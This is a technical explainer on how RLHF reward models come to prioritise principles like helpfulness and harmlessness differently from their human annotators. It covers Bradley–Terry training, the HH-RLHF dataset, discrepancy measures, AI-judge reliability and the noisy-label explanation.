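# Why reward models rank values differently from the people who labelled their training data

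## How human choices become a reward score

A reward model is a language model that a developer has retrained to give an answer a single number representing how much people would prefer that answer. Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but most people can read two answers and pick one. In RLHF, people make many such choices, and a developer trains a reward model to predict them. The reward model then scores far more answers than anyone could pay people to read.

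People judge answers by standards such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, here called principles. When two answers are compared, the same one is usually better by all of these principles. When the principles conflict, the reward model may favour a different one from the one its annotators favoured. This can happen because training gives the model very little information about the annotators' judgement.

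### One pair through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a former colleague's private email address. One answer explains how to find it, and the other declines because the colleague may not want it shared. An annotator reads both and chooses one. The prompt, the two answers and the label recording the choice form a preference pair.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic gathered pairs like this. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, chatted with a model that offered two answers at every turn. They picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four pairs. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice. Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the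 rest equally, so a clear but modest preference looks the same in the training data as an overwhelming one.

The reward model itself starts as an ordinary language model, the base model. Such a model reads a text and computes a number for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To make a reward model, the developer takes off this output layer and puts on one with a single output, the step that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the most common version. The network reads the prompt followed by the answer. At the last token its internal state is a long list of numbers, h(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the answer. The new layer multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results:

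r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Only the weights w are new. At first, everything in h comes from what the base model learned before training on any preference pairs. Bai and colleagues also added an intermediate stage, training their models on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on the crowdworkers' choices.

Training runs each answer in a pair through the network separately and compares the two scores. It then adjusts the weights so that the chosen answer scores higher relative to the rejected one. Developers usually go through the data only once, because a model that sees the same pairs repeatedly tends to memorise them.

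### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn two scores into a prediction, developers nearly always use a rule that the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. The rule assumes that the chance of one answer being preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here sigmoid(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The difference m is the margin. The quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

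loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the half-trained model scores the answer with the email advice at 1.4 and the refusal at 0.4. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model implies a 73% chance that an annotator picks the advice. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the advice. If the annotator picked the refusal, the margin is −1, the model gave that choice a probability of only 27%, and the loss is 1.31.

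By the same formula, the correction a pair makes to its margin equals one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the email case, the correction is 0.27 if the annotator agreed with the model and 0.73 if not. When the model favours the annotator's choice by a margin of 3, it gives that choice a probability of 95%, and the correction falls to 0.05. Pairs that the model predicts confidently and correctly therefore soon have little effect on training, and most of the later training pressure comes from pairs it still gets wrong or scores closely.

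Since the formula uses only the difference between two scores, a score has no meaning on its own. Scores of 1.4 and 0.4 mean the same as scores of 101.4 and 100.4. For this reason, Bai and colleagues warn against comparing raw scores from two reward models, and they subtract each model's average score on a common set of texts before comparing them. They also convert score differences to the Elo scale used for chess ratings, where a difference of 1 equals about 174 points.

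### A choice without a reason

In the email case, an annotator who chose the advice may have thought that helping the user mattered more than the colleague's privacy, seen no privacy problem, or simply found the refusal curt. The label and the loss are the same in each case. Oprea and Bâra (2026) describe this difficulty more generally in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. Annotators weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, but the model receives only their overall choice. It has to infer from many such choices which principle decided them.

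Conflict pairs, in which one principle favours the first answer and another favours the second, help with that inference. Suppose, for simplicity, that a score is just a weighted sum, a times helpfulness plus b times harmlessness. If one answer leads by 2 points on helpfulness and by 1 on harmlessness, it wins under any positive weights, so an annotator's choice of it is little evidence of whether a or b should be larger. If the email advice leads by 2 on helpfulness but trails by 3 on harmlessness, its margin is 2a − 3b. That is positive only if a is more than one and a half times b, so the annotator's choice is evidence about the weights.

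Real reward models have a long list of internal numbers, rather than one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Many of these numbers may happen to correlate with the annotators' choices, so even when annotators choose between a more helpful response and a more harmless one, their choice has several possible explanations.

When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, the answer a reward model scores higher depends on the pairs it was trained on. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models from the same base models on helpfulness pairs alone, on harmlessness pairs alone, and on both together. In their example, an email request raises a question of privacy. The model trained on harmlessness pairs scored the refusal higher. The model trained on helpfulness pairs scored the informative answer higher, and so did the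 model trained on both, though it gave that answer a lower score than the helpfulness model did. The ranking within each model is firmer evidence than this difference in scores, because scores from separately trained models share no zero point.

### Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data

Tanwar and Atanasova trained on HH-RLHF, a collection of preference pairs that Anthropic built for the 2022 work by Bai and colleagues. The dataset is old for the field but still heavily used. Tanwar and Atanasova count over 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026 and more than 501 public reward models trained on it, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses it with a much newer base model, Qwen3-8B. Much of the evidence about conflicting principles comes from this dataset, so it matters what Anthropic asked the annotators to do.

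Anthropic gave workers two different tasks. In the helpfulness task, workers asked the model for advice or for help with writing or planning, and chose the answer that was more helpful and honest. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into saying something offensive or dangerous (known as red teaming), and chose the answer that was *more harmful*. For training, Anthropic reversed the choices from the harmlessness task, so that the less harmful answer counts as the chosen one.

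Anthropic had workers choose the more harmful answer because, in early trials, asking them to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful answer confused some of them and produced errors. Choosing the worse answer also let them push a conversation as far as it would go. But the conversations drifted towards worse and worse answers, which Bai and colleagues came to regret because it left the data with few examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request. As a result, a flat refusal was enough to score well.

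Anthropic deliberately let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. At one stage, about 20 of them produced about 80% of the data.

*CLHA* (2024), a paper on a training method that uses the published subsets, lists their exact sizes. The three helpfulness subsets differ in which systems wrote the answers.

| Subset | Where the answers came from | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
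| Helpful, base | Anthropic's initial assistant model | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Helpful, rejection-sampled | The same kind of model, with an early reward model picking the best of several drafts (usually 16) | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| Helpful, online | Models already trained with RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,007 | 1,137 |
| Harmless, base | Anthropic's initial assistant model | 42,537 | 2,312 |

The training pairs add up to 160,800, which matches the total in *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024). About 74% of them (118,263) are helpfulness pairs. In 63% of the helpfulness pairs, the answers came from systems that an earlier reward model had helped to filter or train. The harmlessness subset has no such pairs. Bai and colleagues mention about 2,000 rejection-sampled harmlessness comparisons, but the published counts include no subset for them.

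Neither task required annotators to say directly how much help would justify how much risk. The longer instructions for the helpfulness task came closest, since they said the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Some helpfulness labels may therefore already reflect a judgement about harm. The harmlessness labels are narrower, because annotators only had to pick the more harmful answer and could ignore whether either was useful.

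The labels in the harmlessness subset are also strictly relative. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 conversations that ended in a "chosen" harmless answer. They judged 43.7% of them harmful, with the rejected answer being worse. In another 44.5%, the model avoided harm by failing to function, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. Only 11.8% contained a refusal on safety grounds or an explanation of the danger, which is presumably what a developer would want.

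The same audit found almost no overlap in subject matter between the two subsets. Helpfulness conversations covered topics like cooking, history and holidays, while harmlessness conversations covered topics like digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. A reward model trained on both can therefore predict many of the human choices by recognising the type of conversation, without ever weighing help against harm within an answer. The request for a colleague's email address is harder to handle this way because it could have come from either subset.

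### What developers do with the score

*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the two usual ways to use a reward model. The simpler one is to have a language model write several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the developer trains the language model (the policy) to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as (the reference policy).

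The second use has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives. If training could reach the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, the resulting policy would be

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The left side is the probability that the optimised policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference policy does. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

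Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers, which again leaves the margin. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give the email advice and the refusal, and the advice scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the optimised policy gives the advice e times as often as the refusal, or 73% to 27%, the same split that the Bradley–Terry model gives for the annotators' choices. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. Bai and colleagues set the corresponding penalty weight to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. In practice, training stops well short of the formula's optimum, but under a weak penalty, a modest lean in the reward model towards one principle can still become almost a fixed rule in the assistant.

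## Comparing the priorities of annotators and reward model

To find out whether a reward model ranks values differently from its annotators, a researcher needs to derive both rankings in the same way. The researcher takes the pairs of answers in which principles conflict and counts how often each principle prevails, first in the annotators' labels and then in the model's choices, where the model's choice is the answer it scores higher. The gap is the difference between the two sets of counts.

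*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of measures for this comparison. The paper takes the word "discretion" from legal theory, where it means a court's freedom to decide when the law does not settle a case. Annotators have similar freedom when the principles point to different answers.

### Conflict, consensus and indifference

The method starts from a list of principles. For every pair, each principle favours the first answer, the second, or neither. The pair then falls into one of three classes:

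- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

A pair's class also depends on the list of principles. The pair about a colleague's email address is a conflict if the list contains both helpfulness and privacy, but a consensus in favour of the advice if helpfulness is the only principle. A longer list leaves fewer pairs indifferent, but Buyl and colleagues expect it to create more conflicts.

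When there is a consensus, an annotator who picks the other answer goes against the whole list. Buyl and colleagues call the rate at which this happens arbitrariness. When there is a conflict, they ask how often one principle, c, prevails over another, c′:

win rate of c over c′ = (pairs where the annotator chose the answer c favours) / (all pairs where c and c′ favour different answers)

They call this supremacy. A list of 21 principles has 210 pairs, so they condense the win rates into one weight w per principle. They choose the weights so that, for any two principles c and c′, sigmoid(w_c − w_c′) is as close as possible to the observed rate at which c wins over c′, giving more influence to pairs that conflict often. This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to principles instead of answers. They then sort the principles by weight to get the priority order.

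The last measure, the discrepancy, is the share of pairings that two priority orders rank differently. It is 0 for identical orders, 1 for opposite ones, and about 0.5 for unrelated ones.

### How 42 choices can reverse two priorities

Take a made-up dataset of 3,000 pairs, of which 300 are conflict pairs, 100 for each pairing of three principles.

| Conflict (100 pairs each) | Annotators' labels | Reward model | Fewest choices that must differ |
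|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness against helpfulness | 70 to 30 | 45 to 55 | 25 |
| Honesty against helpfulness | 60 to 40 | 58 to 42 | 2 |
| Harmlessness against honesty | 55 to 45 | 40 to 60 | 15 |

With helpfulness fixed at 0, the annotators' labels give harmlessness a weight of about 0.76 and honesty 0.48, while the reward model's choices give honesty 0.28 and harmlessness −0.16. The annotators' order is therefore harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness, and the model's is honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness. The two orders differ on two of the three pairs of values, a discrepancy of 67%.

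As few as 42 changed choices are enough for this. If the model agrees with every other label, it still matches 2,958 of 3,000, or 98.6%, so a benchmark that reports only overall accuracy would barely show the change.

Conversely, a model could match all three of the annotators' win rates, giving it a discrepancy of zero, while choosing differently in up to 230 of the 300 conflict pairs, as long as its departures in each direction cancel out. If it differed in all 230, its overall agreement would be 92.3%, lower than that of the model with two reversed priorities. Agreement and priority order therefore have to be measured separately.

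The discrepancy also doesn't measure the size of a change. If the model had cut harmlessness's lead over helpfulness from 70–30 to 51–49, their order would be the same and the discrepancy for that pair would be zero, so the win rates are more informative than the ranks.

With 100 pairs per pairing, a win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The annotators' 70–30 preference for harmlessness over helpfulness therefore clearly differs from an even split, but their 55–45 preference for harmlessness over honesty does not. Win rates alone also don't show how many individual choices changed. The shift from 55 to 40 could come from 15 changes, all away from harmlessness, which chance would produce about once in 16,000 tries. It could also come from 55 changes away from harmlessness and 40 toward it, an imbalance that chance would produce about 15% of the time.

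### Results for trained reward models

Buyl and colleagues applied their measures to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. They took 21 principles, including "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech", from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathers principles from the public. They trained two reward models on each dataset, one from Llama-3 8B and one from Mistral-7B, and added the most downloaded reward model for each dataset. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to determine which answer each principle favoured.

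For HH-RLHF, the paper's appendix gives the sizes of the base helpfulness subset. This looks like a mistake, since the conversations printed in the paper are typical of the harmlessness task.

Between 15% and 20% of the test pairs were conflicts. The table shows the arbitrariness of each set of choices and its discrepancy with the annotators' general preference.

| Source of the choices | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy, PKU |
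|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0 by definition | 0 by definition |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model | 21.0% | 18.3% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked which answer is better | 0.65% | 0.93% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

A discrepancy of 14.3% means that about 30 of the 210 pairings are in a different order, and 28.4% means about 60. On HH-RLHF, the annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came near the bottom, as expected, since the annotators' task was to spot the more harmful answer. No principle won every conflict. The Mistral reward model reproduced much of this order but gave respect for non-Western views far less priority than the annotators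 did.

The measured gap is moderate for reward models trained only on the dataset in question. PKU-SafeRLHF allows a useful comparison because its annotators also labelled helpfulness and safety separately. The priority order in their general preferences differs by 25.6% from the order in their helpfulness labels and by 32.1% from the order in their safety labels. The two trained models differ less from the general preferences, by about 16%. The most downloaded models were also trained on other data, so their larger discrepancies partly reflect other people's labels.

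Some of the 14% to 20% discrepancy is probably sampling noise. The standard errors on HH-RLHF are around 5 percentage points, so the difference between the Llama-3 and Mistral models there means little. The annotators' discrepancy with themselves is zero by definition, but two random halves of their labels would not give exactly the same ranking, so the discrepancy between such halves would be a fairer baseline.

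A single label can also count as many wins. In one of their examples, a user wants to find a rich man online and use him for his money. The annotator chose an answer that gently questioned this plan over one that suggested a different use of the user's time. According to GPT-4o, five principles favoured the chosen answer, including free speech and human equality, and two favoured the other. The choice therefore counts as ten wins, one for each pair of opposing principles. One of these is free speech over not acting human, a comparison the annotator may never have thought about. As *Beyond Preferences* (2026) also points out, a label does not record the reason for a choice, so a high win rate shows only which principles the choices fit.

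### Three gaps that studies often merge

Buyl and colleagues measured everything on test pairs, which their own models had not seen in training. Other studies compare reward models with people in different ways, and the results do not mean the same thing. There are three gaps to keep apart:

1. The model against the labels on its training pairs. A gap here means that training failed to fit the annotators' choices.
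2. The model against the labels on held-out pairs from the same collection. A gap here can also mean that the model fitted the training pairs without learning a rule that carries over.
3. The model against new raters who labelled none of the data. A gap here can also mean that the new raters and the annotators want different things.

Only the first two concern distortion between label and model.

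Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured the first two gaps on the same pairs. They trained 25 reward models from the small language model Llama-3.2-1B, each on a different subset of the same data. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets. For each pair, they compared the average probability that the 20 models trained on it gave to the human choice with the average for the other 5 models. They did this for PRISM and Community, two collections of conversations that the users themselves had rated.

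When people had chosen an answer that complied with the request, the models usually predicted this choice, even on pairs they had not seen. They were worse at predicting refusals and largely had to memorise them. This difference matters for how reward models weigh helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model may reproduce its annotators' preference for refusals on the training pairs but lose much of it on the new prompts it scores in use, and testing only on training pairs would not reveal that loss.

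Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a larger model from the same family and reached the same conclusions. They held out whole users rather than single pairs, so the gap they measured on held-out data may partly reflect differences between people. They think this effect is small because their results varied much more within users than between them.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gives an example of the third gap. Elle gave seven public reward models multiple-choice questions on controversial topics, turned each model's scores for the options into a distribution of opinions, and compared it with the answers of people in PRISM and in US opinion surveys. The models' match with PRISM respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is a perfect match. On the survey questions, the models' distributions were closest to those of people from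 the American South and people with less formal education. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) makes a similar comparison with volunteers' judgements of people, things and concepts from Wikipedia, collected on the website EloEverything.

Comparing a reward model with new raters helps show whose priorities it represents, but it cannot show that the model's priorities differ from those of its own annotators. Suppose the annotators favour harmlessness over helpfulness 70 to 30, and the new raters are evenly split. A model that matches the annotators perfectly will differ from the new raters by 20 points, even though training distorted nothing. If training instead shifts the model to an even split, it will match the new raters exactly despite having lost the annotators' preference.

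A study of the labels alone cannot show any of the three gaps. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) classified the values expressed in HH-RLHF and found information seeking and knowledge to be the most common. It counted values in both chosen and rejected answers, so its results show how often a value appears but little about whether annotators preferred answers that express it. Feature imprint, a measure discussed under the first explanation, does involve the reward model, because it estimates how much each trait of an answer adds to the model's score.

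### The AI judge that applies the principles

Calculating a win rate requires knowing which answer each principle favours. Annotators seldom record this, so researchers usually ask a language model, which is the weakest point of the method. Buyl and colleagues showed GPT-4o the prompt, both answers and one principle at a time, and let it reply that neither answer fitted the principle better. They ran each comparison in both orders and dropped the few verdicts that depended on the order (0.7% on HH-RLHF and 3% on PKU-SafeRLHF). This removes one known bias, but the remaining verdicts could still be wrong, and the paper's definitions assume a judge that makes no mistakes. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a principle like "reject cruelty" takes discretion.

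Asking an AI judge about one principle at a time is at least better than asking which answer is better under the whole list, because an overall verdict would bring the judge's own priorities into a measurement of someone else's. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave six AI judges the exact result for each of five criteria and told them not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted. The judges still picked one in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. With step-by-step reasoning, the three models in a follow-up test broke this instruction in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But when GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, read the actual answers and had no stated rule for trade-offs, it picked a winner without declaring its own rule in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

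Single-principle verdicts are unstable, though. Clifford, Amir and colleagues had six language models apply the same written principles to the same pairs of answers (*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, 2026). When two models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured only 72% of the time. Two runs of the same model agreed 80.5% of the time. A language model had derived these principles from preference data, and many were vague, so a carefully written list might produce more agreement.

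Reliability also differs between principles. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 AI judges to compare answers on 87 attributes. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. The win rates involving honesty in the three-principle example therefore deserve less trust than the one for harmlessness against helpfulness.

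Agreement between judges is only indirect evidence that they are right. In a small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges agreed with each other much more than three human annotators did about how comprehensive an analysis was (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, which is itself a poor standard because the annotators agreed so little. A larger comparison, with 162 annotators, is more favourable to AI judges. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) reports that its judge matched the human majority in 73.0% to 78.9% of comparisons, while individual people matched the majority of the others in 52.2% to 73.0%.

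Even a judge that matches the majority may be wrong about a particular annotator. Pan and colleagues tested this using only human scores from MultiPref, a dataset in which each rater scores the answers on separate criteria and also gives an overall preference. When a rater's own scores favoured one answer without any conflict, the rater's overall preference went against them in only 0.6% of cases. When they replaced those scores with the average of other raters' scores for the same pair, the figure rose to 28.8%. Using a single other rater's scores produced a similar rise, so averaging was not the cause.

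This result changes how to read the arbitrariness figures. Buyl and colleagues define consensus by the same rule, and their annotators on HH-RLHF went against it 28.9% of the time. The near-identical numbers are a coincidence, since the datasets and criteria differ. But MultiPref shows that annotators can follow their own view of the principles almost perfectly and still look arbitrary when someone else applies the principles. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets the annotators' departures from consensus as misreading or ignoring the principles. The MultiPref result suggests a milder explanation for many of them, which is that the annotator and GPT-4o judged the answers differently under the same principles. GPT-4o's own arbitrariness of under 1% also fits this explanation, since the same model made both the choices and the judgements about how the principles applied.

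### What follows if the judge errs

The judge's verdicts apply to both the labels and the model's choices, so a model that agreed with every label would have zero discrepancy, however bad the judge was. But the judge's errors can shrink or hide a real discrepancy, or make it appear under the wrong principle.

Random mistakes by the judge shrink the measured gap between the annotators' priorities and the reward model's. If the judge mixed up the harmless and helpful answers in 20% of the pairs where the two values conflict, harmlessness's win rate would fall from 70% to 62% in the labels (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62) and rise from 45% to 47% in the model's choices, reducing the measured gap from 25 points to 15.

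Mistakes on pairs without a conflict can distort the results more than mistakes on conflict pairs, because there are many more pairs without a conflict. Suppose that the judge gets harmlessness wrong in 45 of these 2,700 pairs, less than 2% of them. Harmlessness and helpfulness actually favour the same answer in these 45 pairs, and both the annotators and the model chose it, but the mistakes make the pairs look like conflicts that helpfulness won. Harmlessness then appears to win 70 of 145 conflicts in the labels (48%) and 45 of 145 in the model's choices (31%). Because helpfulness now appears to win most conflicts in both, the results no longer show the reversal between the annotators and the model.

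If the judge and the reward model share a bias, the model's priorities will look different from what they are. For example, if the judge tends to call longer answers more helpful and the model scores longer answers higher, the model will seem to put helpfulness first when it is only responding to length.

The best remedy is to have the annotators apply the principles themselves. MultiPref makes this possible on a useful scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as having 10,461 pairs with four human annotations each, and every annotation includes separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A researcher can use each annotator's own preferences to find the pairs where these principles conflict, then check which response a reward model scores higher.

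If only an AI judge is available, human verdicts on single principles can at least show how often it errs. *RLBFF* (2025) introduced PrincipleBench, a test set of such verdicts. Three annotators judged each answer, and the set includes only verdicts on which all three agreed. Its principles concern matters like missing information, repetition and awkward phrasing, so it cannot test how a judge assesses harm. Requiring unanimity also removes the cases that people find hard, so a judge will probably do worse on real conflict pairs than on this set.

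## First explanation: the labels are noisy or inconsistent

A reward model may disagree with a label because the label is wrong. An annotator can misread an answer, click carelessly, or choose almost at random between two similar answers. Training pushes the model to fit that label, but also the labels on thousands of similar pairs. If most of those labels favour the better answer, the model will score it higher and appear to disagree with its annotators, so on this view many disagreements are a sign that training worked.

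### How many wrong labels to expect

Bai and colleagues found that the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic had kept the workers who wrote the most sophisticated and varied conversations, rather than selecting for accuracy, guessing that they would also judge answers well. It did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers with broken web links.

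A rough calculation turns the 63% into an error rate. Suppose that every pair has one right choice, and that a worker and a researcher each miss it independently with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.63

This gives an e of about 0.25, so a reward model that had learned the right choice for every pair would disagree with about a quarter of the workers' labels.

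Actual reward models disagree with almost exactly that many labels. Revel and colleagues found 26% for a model with 435 million parameters. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, found 25% for one built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about 18 times larger. The match suggests that noisy labels may explain the disagreement, but a model could also disagree with 25% of labels because it gets correct ones wrong. Assuming that each pair has one right choice is also crude, since people often want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators' preferences diverged in about 39% of pairs.

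To test whether the disputed labels were mistakes, Xu and colleagues trained one small assistant on the original HH-RLHF labels and another on a copy in which they had flipped the 25% that the reward model disagreed with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged each assistant's answers against those of the model both had started from. The assistant trained on the original labels won 51.0% of the comparisons, and the one trained on flipped labels won 55.7%. With 4,000 test prompts, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the same experiment on a dataset of summaries, flipping the disputed labels raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%, which is within sampling error.

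The HH-RLHF result suggests that flipping corrected more labels than it corrupted, at least as judged by Claude. But flipping reverses every label that contradicts the reward model, including any that reflected a priority missing from the model. If the reward model gave too little weight to harmlessness, the flipped data would too, and a judge with a similar bias would still rate the result favorably.

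Some labels may be arbitrary without being mistaken. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a small test in which trained in-house annotators and outside annotators judged the same 209 pairs, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie and the other did not. Most of the disagreements were therefore about whether there was any difference worth noting, and forcing annotators to choose would turn many of them into contradictory labels.

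Clearer instructions can also remove much of the disagreement. According to *BeaverTails* (2023), a paper on a safety dataset, annotators and researchers at first disagreed about whether an answer had to be correct to count as harmless, and about how an assistant should handle topics like gun control. After the researchers replaced their overly simple criteria, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. HH-RLHF had no such revision, since Anthropic left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" to the workers. For comparison, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which would mean an error rate of about 16% by the same calculation as above.

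The arbitrariness figures from Buyl and colleagues also fit this explanation. The two reward models they trained on HH-RLHF went against a consensus of principles about 22% of the time, compared with 29% for the annotators. Training seems to have averaged out some of the annotators' inconsistency.

### What SEAL measured

The most detailed evidence comes from *SEAL*, in which Revel and colleagues compared two public reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. OpenAssistant trained the earlier model on three datasets for question answering, summarisation and instruction following, and the later one on the same three plus HH-RLHF. *SEAL* scored all 160,800 HH-RLHF training pairs with both models, so its results show how well the later model fitted labels it had trained on.

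They also had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, read each of the 321,600 conversations and label the final answer. Most labels were yes-or-no: is the answer helpful, harmless, honest, eloquent, a refusal, a breach of privacy, and so on. A regression then estimated how much each trait adds to an answer's score:

score = α(pair) + Σ β(trait) × [1 if the answer has the trait, otherwise 0] + error

The coefficient β is the trait's feature imprint. The term α(pair) is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This leaves the margin, which is explained by the traits that the two answers do not share. If GPT-4 Turbo labelled both answers harmless, the pair adds nothing to the estimate for harmlessness.

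| Trait of the answer | Imprint before HH-RLHF | Imprint after HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Positive in tone | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaches privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |

The two models' scores cover ranges of similar width (14.0 and 14.7 points), so the columns are roughly comparable. For the request for a colleague's email address, GPT-4 Turbo might have labelled the advice helpful, harmful and a breach of privacy, and the refusal harmless and unhelpful. Adding up the imprints for those labels, the earlier model would prefer the advice by about 2.3 points, while the later one would prefer the refusal by about 2.7. Training on HH-RLHF therefore changed the model's priorities greatly, in the direction Anthropic wanted.

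However, the imprints describe only the reward model. Revel and colleagues did not run the same regression on the annotators' choices, so the table does not show whether harmlessness had a larger or smaller lead in the labels. An imprint also differs from a win rate. Honesty has a negative imprint even though GPT-4 Turbo labelled 96.3% of the chosen answers honest, compared with 93.5% of the rejected ones, presumably because other traits common in honest answers account for their success.

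Some of the trait labels also depend on which model assigns them. Revel and colleagues repeated the labelling on a random 1% of the data with two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The labels largely agreed for harmlessness and somewhat less for helpfulness, but for eloquence and tone they were in some cases uncorrelated. The fall in eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81 is therefore much weaker evidence than the rise in harmlessness.

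### The pairs the model kept getting wrong

Before training on HH-RLHF, the reward model agreed with the human label on 57% of pairs. Afterwards it agreed on 74%, which leaves the 26% mentioned above. (The abstract that Revel and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025 ties the 26% to pairs where the AI labeller disagreed with the humans, but the paper itself calculates it over the whole dataset.) Some pairs even moved the wrong way:

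| Reward model and human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before and after | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed before, agreed after | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed before, disagreed after | 8% | 47% |
| Disagreed before and after | 18% | 34% |

The last column shows the central finding. GPT-4 Turbo usually agreed with the annotators where the reward model had agreed with them all along, but where the reward model persistently disagreed with them, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model about two-thirds of the time. Different developers had trained the two systems separately, yet both tended to disagree with the same human labels. The obvious reading is that many of those labels were wrong, and Revel and colleagues consider confusion in the dataset a major cause of the disagreement.

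But the percentages in that column cover only 27% of the pairs, because GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in the other 73%. (The 86% cannot refer to all pairs, because 86% of 48% is 41%, which is already more than 27%.) If the 27% were spread evenly over the four groups, GPT-4 Turbo's labels would have agreed with the reward model in about 17% of the model's disagreements with the annotators, agreed with the annotators in about 10%, and favoured neither in the other 73%.

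Those 73% could be near-ties, which would fit the noisy-label explanation, and Revel and colleagues did find many pairs indistinguishable when they read them. But yes-or-no labels can miss large differences, because two answers can both be labelled helpful even when one is far more useful. Anthropic had also discarded the weakest preferences, so the annotator had reported more than a minimal difference in every remaining pair.

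GPT-4 Turbo may also have missed much of the harm. It labelled only 5.8% of the chosen answers harmful. In the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, 43.7% of the chosen answers from the harmlessness subset were harmful. If their sample was typical, harmful answers from that subset alone would make up about 12% of all chosen answers in HH-RLHF, twice GPT-4 Turbo's figure.

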